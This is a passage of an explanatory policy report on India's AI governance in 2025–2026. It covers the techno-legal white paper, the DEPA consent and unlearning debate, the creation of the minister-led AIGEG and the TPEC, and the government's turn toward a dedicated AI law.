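The office acknowledges that its safeguards can conflict with other aims. According to AMLEGALS, it warns that protecting privacy sometimes makes a model less useful or less inclusive. In the hospital example, the noise that hides one patient also obscures what the model could have learned from a rare tumour that only twenty patients had, so accuracy tends to fall most for the people with the least data. Fairness also conflicts with data minimisation, the rule that an organisation should collect only what it needs. To find out whether the model fails more often for members of Scheduled Tribes, the hospitals need to know who belongs to one, which is sensitive information they would otherwise have no reason to hold.

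Many of the people most exposed to AI never use it. Next IAS describes the office's distinction between an AI user and an "AI subject", such as someone whose welfare claim an official's software rejects. The subject may not know that software was involved, and consent records do little to protect a person who cannot refuse. The remedies in the summary are sensible, mostly old-fashioned, and more dependent on officials than on code: impact assessments, disclosure, a human at critical decision points and a way to complain.

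The office regards takedowns of deepfakes as insufficient because people quickly upload the same material elsewhere. It favours labels and cryptographic metadata that record where content came from, but these depend on the toolmaker's cooperation. A fraudster can choose a tool that adds no label, so the absence of a label is very weak evidence that content is genuine.

### Consent and the fight over DEPA

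The sharpest dispute concerns the people whose data train the models. Sinha wrote in 2025 that the Guidelines present DEPA as a possible way out of what Sinha called a "trade-off" between privacy and innovation. MeitY took the idea further on 31 October 2026. Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026) reports that its secretary, S. Krishnan, launched a handbook on DEPA for AI training that day. The handbook combines contractual permissions, controlled computing environments and privacy safeguards, according to Business Standard's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026). Developers send their programs to the institutions, which keep their data.

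Critics complained that the handbook serves institutions and model builders but overlooks the people the data comes from. They also argued that it offers little new, since Britain's National Health Service and Finland already run secure environments for research on health data. iSPIRT answered both points in *DEPA is India’s structural response to AI’s prevailing political economy*.

Its main reply is that consent is "permission, not protection". A patient can agree to everything and still find her details in a model's output. Requiring everyone's consent can also bias the data. When hospitals in a Canadian stroke registry had to obtain each patient's agreement, 6.9% of the patients who consented died in hospital, against 21.7% of those who did not, presumably because the sickest often couldn't sign. A model trained only on the patients who consented would have greatly underestimated how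 severe strokes are.

The Canadian figures are good evidence against making individual consent the only route to medical research, but not evidence that patients need no say. Even if a clean room stops a developer from copying a woman's scan, she may still object to helping that company build a product. iSPIRT accepts that consent must remain where the law requires it, and proposes "data collaboratives" that would bargain on behalf of many people and share the proceeds. Technical design can't ensure that these collaboratives would actually represent patients, because that depends on who runs them.

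On novelty, iSPIRT argues that a common standard is what adds value. It cites an American-led brain tumour project in which 71 institutions spent years negotiating separate agreements and connecting their systems. Standard contracts that software can read could plausibly save much of that work. They could also spare small developers the cost of building every safeguard themselves, which matters because the office expects compliance to be expensive.

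The method is weakest when someone withdraws consent. A bank can stop sharing a customer's statement, but once a model has been trained on her record, the record's influence is spread across the model's parameters. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove that influence without retraining the whole model. Vision IAS's *White Paper on ‘Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework’* (2026) lists it among the technologies the office hopes to use, along with synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones. iSPIRT, the office's partner at the December roundtable, calls unlearning "an unsolved computer science problem" unless the developer retrains the whole model, at a cost of millions of dollars.

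That cost applies to large language models. The hospitals could probably afford to retrain a small tumour detector every few months, leaving out the scans of patients who had withdrawn. Between retrainings, differential privacy would help by limiting how much any one record affects the model, but a court might not accept that as erasure. Nobody should promise patients that their data can be removed from a large general-purpose model.

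### The other white papers and the next step

The techno-legal paper was the second of three. Like the others, it is only explanatory, so its five stages create no duties beyond those in existing law.

The first white paper, "Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure", came out in December 2025 and dealt with who gets to build and use AI. According to DSCI's *Summary of White Paper on Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure* (2026), the office argued that wider access to infrastructure was crucial for villages, small institutions and start-ups to share in the benefits of AI.

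The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser published the third, "Advancing Indigenous Foundation Models", in March 2026. Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The subject matters to the techno-legal approach because controls at the first three stages are much easier to impose on a model built in India. An Indian hospital that rents a foreign model over the internet can filter its inputs and outputs and restrict what an agent does, but the developer has already collected the data and trained the model abroad.

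The government has since moved to give the approach more official weight. On 8 October 2026, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month as the foundation of a techno-legal regulatory framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the paper had not appeared by 6 December and that MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models.

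## The coordinating group: from proposal to a minister-led body, 2026

The Guidelines and the techno-legal white paper depend on many ministries and regulators acting consistently. The drafting committee wanted a new group, chaired by the PSA, to coordinate these bodies. When MeitY set up the group in April 2026, the IT minister became its chair and Sood became one of its ten members.

### The plans for a group under the PSA

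The idea came from Ravindran's Subcommittee, which proposed an Inter-Ministerial AI Coordination Committee in January 2025. According to the creative-industries site Creative First, the Subcommittee thought departments and regulators were handling AI harms in a fragmented way. It accepted that specialised sectors need their own regulators, but also wanted a common approach. Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report* describes the proposed committee as part of an "empowered mechanism", which suggests the Subcommittee wanted more than a discussion forum.

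In November 2025 the drafting committee renamed the body the AI Governance Group (AIGG) and, in the Guidelines that MeitY published, suggested the PSA as chair. The committee wanted "a small and effective decision-making body", but its suggested membership included at least fourteen institutions, half of them regulators or similar bodies. It called the list illustrative, so MeitY was free to change it.

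The AIGG was to coordinate policy, oversee national initiatives, promote useful applications, and study risks and gaps in the law. It could also issue guidelines to make firms comply with Indian law, but regulators would handle enforcement. As chair, Sood would have led the government's main forum for deciding AI policy.

His office's January 2026 white paper relied on the same institutions. DSCI names the AIGG and the AI Safety Institute as supporting bodies for the techno-legal framework. Public TV reported the office's view that a policy instrument succeeds only if it is implemented effectively. According to press reports, the PSA would also chair the AIGG in this version. If they were right, Sood's office was promoting a body its own head would lead, though it was also following the Guidelines.

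At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 16 February 2026, Sood spoke about AI's potential for both benefit and harm and about safeguards for children. He had already called AI a "profound dual-use technology" in his preface to the Guidelines, and the drafting committee had suggested that India could lead in building techno-legal tools for child safety. The day before his remarks, the Press Information Bureau published an explainer in which the AIGG was still the planned coordinating body. The change of plan became public only two months later.

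### MeitY's order of 13 April

The new body is called the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG). MeitY created it through an office memorandum, a routine administrative order, published as *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026). Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, chairs the group, and Jitin Prasada, the minister of state, is vice-chair. The order is dated 13 April, and the government announced the group on 16 April, according to Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw*.

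| | AIGG, as proposed in November 2025 | AIGEG, as set up in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | PSA | IT minister |
| Vice-chair | None listed | Minister of state for electronics and IT |
| Ministries and departments | MeitY, home affairs, external affairs, science and technology, telecommunications | MeitY (convener), economic affairs, science and technology, telecommunications |
| Regulators and similar bodies | Telecoms, competition, data protection, banking, securities, medical research, universities | None |
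| Advisers | NITI Aayog, Office of the PSA | PSA, Chief Economic Adviser, NITI Aayog |
| National security | No separate seat | National Security Council Secretariat |

MeitY holds three of the ten seats, including that of its secretary, S. Krishnan. As convener, he would normally call the meetings and circulate the papers.

The absence of regulators has drawn the most criticism. Nadkarni, in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, called it a "notable gap" that had raised questions about how comprehensive the arrangement was. The absence is awkward because the group's first task is to coordinate policy across ministries, departments and sector regulators. The Reserve Bank, for example, has no seat on the group, but if it disagreed with the AIGEG about AI in lending, the Reserve Bank would hold the legal power.

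One possible defence is that regulators are supposed to keep some distance from ministers, and a central banker who sat on a minister's committee might find it harder to resist the minister later. This is a guess, not an official explanation. IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group* says only that regulators will keep their roles in their own fields.

### Deploy, pilot or defer

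MeitY took six of the AIGEG's nine tasks almost word for word from the Guidelines. The other three concern jobs and the pace of adoption, which explains the "Economic" in the name. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* connects the group to the Economic Survey, the finance ministry's annual review of the economy. The Survey had called for an authority to align AI use with "labour realities" and social stability.

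The group has to work with industry and others to draw up a ten-year roadmap for AI deployment. The roadmap should cover which jobs AI will affect, where in the country the effects will be concentrated, and how far AI will replace workers or help them do their existing work.

It must also sort AI uses into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", based on whether India has the data, skills and legal frameworks for each use and whether workers can adjust. The order gives no examples, but an app that identifies crop diseases from photographs might go under "deploy" if it had been trained on enough Indian crops and farm advisers knew how to use it. A tool that reads chest X-rays might stay at "pilot" until district hospitals had trained staff to check its results. Software that could replace most of a city's call-centre workers might go under "defer", even if it worked perfectly, because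 the workers would have no other jobs to go to.

The last case shows that the test is unusual, since AI regulation more often sorts uses by how much harm they could do, as the EU's AI Act does. A use can be ready for deployment and still be dangerous. A police force might have the cameras, photographs and trained officers for face recognition, and the main objection would be what happens to people it wrongly identifies. The order lists legal frameworks among the things to check, but not the severity of possible harm, so India would still need the separate risk classification that the drafting committee recommended.

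The order doesn't give the AIGEG power to stop a company from selling a product in the "defer" category, but the label could still affect which products get public money. In April 2026, officials expected the group to direct most funding to a few uses in healthcare, agriculture and education, with measurable results within 12 to 18 months, according to *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026). A start-up that depends on government support would have to take the categories seriously, but a large private company could probably ignore them.

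The group's other economic task is to assess AI's effects on the labour market in advance and plan for them, allowing for informality, differences in skill and regional variation. Informality makes this very difficult because most Indian workers have no formal employment contract. When a firm stops sending typing work to people at home, the lost work may not be recorded as a layoff. Officials told Aryan that they planned consultations to identify the affected jobs and would prioritise retraining. But the labour ministry has no seat on the AIGEG, which is at least as strange as the absence of the regulators.

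### The expert committee

The AIGEG gets specialist advice from the Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC). The drafting committee had wanted a small group with experience in frontier research, engineering, law and policy, public administration and national security. Tech Observer's *MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India’s AI Governance Framework* lists MeitY's secretary as chair and two academics as members, Ravindran and Rajat Moona, the director of IIT Gandhinagar. The other members represent three industry bodies: Nasscom for software and services, DSCI for data protection and cybersecurity, and MAIT for hardware.

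Industry has three seats and academics have two, and no member represents workers, consumers or patients. Tech Observer nonetheless describes this composition as a balance of academic and industry expertise. Industry bodies know a great deal about what their members are building and what compliance would cost, but they are less likely to volunteer that a profitable product should be delayed.

The TPEC briefs the AIGEG on new AI capabilities, risks, regulatory gaps, developments abroad and India's AI diplomacy. News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026) reports that, according to the ministry, the AIGEG sets strategy and coordinates policy, while the TPEC turns technical and policy questions into advice the AIGEG can act on. MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* still calls the AIGEG the "AI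 Governance Group". Officials seem to have copied the text from the Guidelines without updating the name.

Sources disagree on when MeitY announced the committee. Tech Observer gives 13 April, but News On AIR reported the announcement on 18 April, and IANS's *MeitY forms tech policy panel to guide AI governance group* (2026) also dates it to that day. The announcement more likely came on 18 April. 13 April may be the date of the order, since MeitY also signed the AIGEG's order a few days before publicising it.

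### What the change means for Sood

According to the official accounts, the AIGEG carries out the recommendations of the Guidelines and the Economic Survey. Neither Vikaspedia nor IndiaAI explains why the minister replaced the PSA as chair. The new economic tasks might be part of the reason, since decisions about jobs are more obviously political than decisions about technical standards. Vaishnaw may also have wanted control of a subject for which his ministry is responsible. He approved the MeitY order that made him chair.

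Unlike an adviser, Vaishnaw, as a minister, can take a proposal to the Cabinet, introduce a bill in Parliament and argue with another minister as an equal. If the AIGG under Sood had asked the home ministry to limit police use of face recognition and the ministry had refused, Sood could have done little except appeal to the prime minister. This is a strong argument for having a minister chair a group whose main purpose is to get ministries to agree.

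The drawback is that MeitY both promotes and oversees AI. It runs the IndiaAI Mission, which by February 2026 had brought in more than 38,000 GPUs and was aiming for 100,000. If a chatbot built with the Mission's support began giving dangerous medical advice, the AIGEG might have to decide whether to recommend tighter rules for such products. MeitY's minister would chair the discussion, MeitY's secretary would have convened it, and the same secretary chairs the committee that would provide the expert advice. Even if everyone acted in good faith, they might be slow to conclude that the ministry had made a mistake.

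Sood would have brought some useful distance from MeitY, because he would have been less tied to the success of any particular MeitY programme. But he would have brought less distance than one might expect from his title, and he would not have been an independent watchdog. His office also promotes Indian AI models and helps to monitor the Mission, and the MeitY-appointed TPEC would have advised him too.

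The minister-led group is probably better able to get decisions carried out but less able to criticise the government's own AI projects. Sood's formal influence has fallen, because a chair can usually decide what a group discusses and when it has reached agreement, while a member can only raise points. He can still advise the prime minister and Cabinet directly, and he may persuade Vaishnaw in private, but how often he does either is not public.

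### The AIGEG and the monitoring system by late 2026

No news outlet appears to have reported a meeting or decision of the AIGEG by early December 2026, nearly eight months after MeitY created it. The group may have met privately, since the order doesn't set a meeting timetable or require it to publish anything. But a hospital or a developer can do little with the "deploy", "pilot" and "defer" categories until the group publishes which uses belong in each.

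The group also needs evidence of harm, which the planned AI incident database is supposed to supply. If a hospital's triage tool and a state's welfare software failed for the same reason, each regulator would see only its own case, but a national database could reveal the common cause. The drafting committee also wanted the database to include classified reports of AI-enabled cyberattacks and disinformation. In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau still listed the working database as a medium-term goal, with only the groundwork due in the short term.

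The AI Safety Institute would supply risk assessments to both the TPEC and the coordinating group. The drafting committee also wanted it to forecast AI's effects on labour and competition, which would help with the AIGEG's economic tasks. The February explainer repeated the recommendation to give the institute adequate resources, so the government evidently considered that work unfinished.

### The turn towards an AI law

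The deepfake rules of February 2026 give platforms three hours to remove synthetic content once a court or competent authority flags it, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). The government then proposed labels that stay visible throughout a video. Nadkarni reports that press organisations, including the Editors Guild of India, demanded that the government withdraw the draft amendments, which they saw as a threat to press freedom. The Software Freedom Law Centre warned of "unprecedented amounts of digital censorship".

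These rules cover only part of the problem, and the government's view of a wider law changed quickly. In November 2025 the drafting committee had concluded that existing law was enough for the time being. By late April 2026, anonymous officials told Aryan that the AIGEG would probably push for a unified legal framework covering every company that offers AI tools in India, including the developers of language models. The group itself had not decided to do so.

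Senior officials then said much the same in public. In June, Vaishnaw said India might need a new legal framework because the Information Technology Act long predates modern AI. On 3 July Krishnan, who eight months earlier had defended the decision not to lead with regulation, said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". He added that his ministry could prepare a draft, but he could not say when a law would emerge.

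When Vaishnaw promised the consultation paper on 8 October, he called safety "the most important point". Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reports that he also wanted the paper to cover skills and deepfakes, and expected industry to take main responsibility for dealing with AI's risks.

At the NDTV World Summit on 23 October, Vaishnaw went further and said AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) reported his view that the risks had crossed a "threshold". The drafting committee had expected new laws only in the long-term stage of its action plan, but the minister was calling for one less than a year after the plan's release.

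Vaishnaw asked his own department to write the consultation paper, although studying the need for legal amendments is one of the AIGEG's tasks. The group may have contributed privately, but MeitY publicly led the work on a law, much as it had before the group existed. Vaishnaw and Krishnan made the main statements about it, while Sood was in the news on other subjects, such as commercial electric vehicles.

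Hindustan Times reported the paper's delay in the context of global concerns about AI and encryption. Taking a few more weeks to understand a new danger is reasonable, but AI models are changing so quickly that MeitY could cite new ones as the reason for another delay in any month of 2027.
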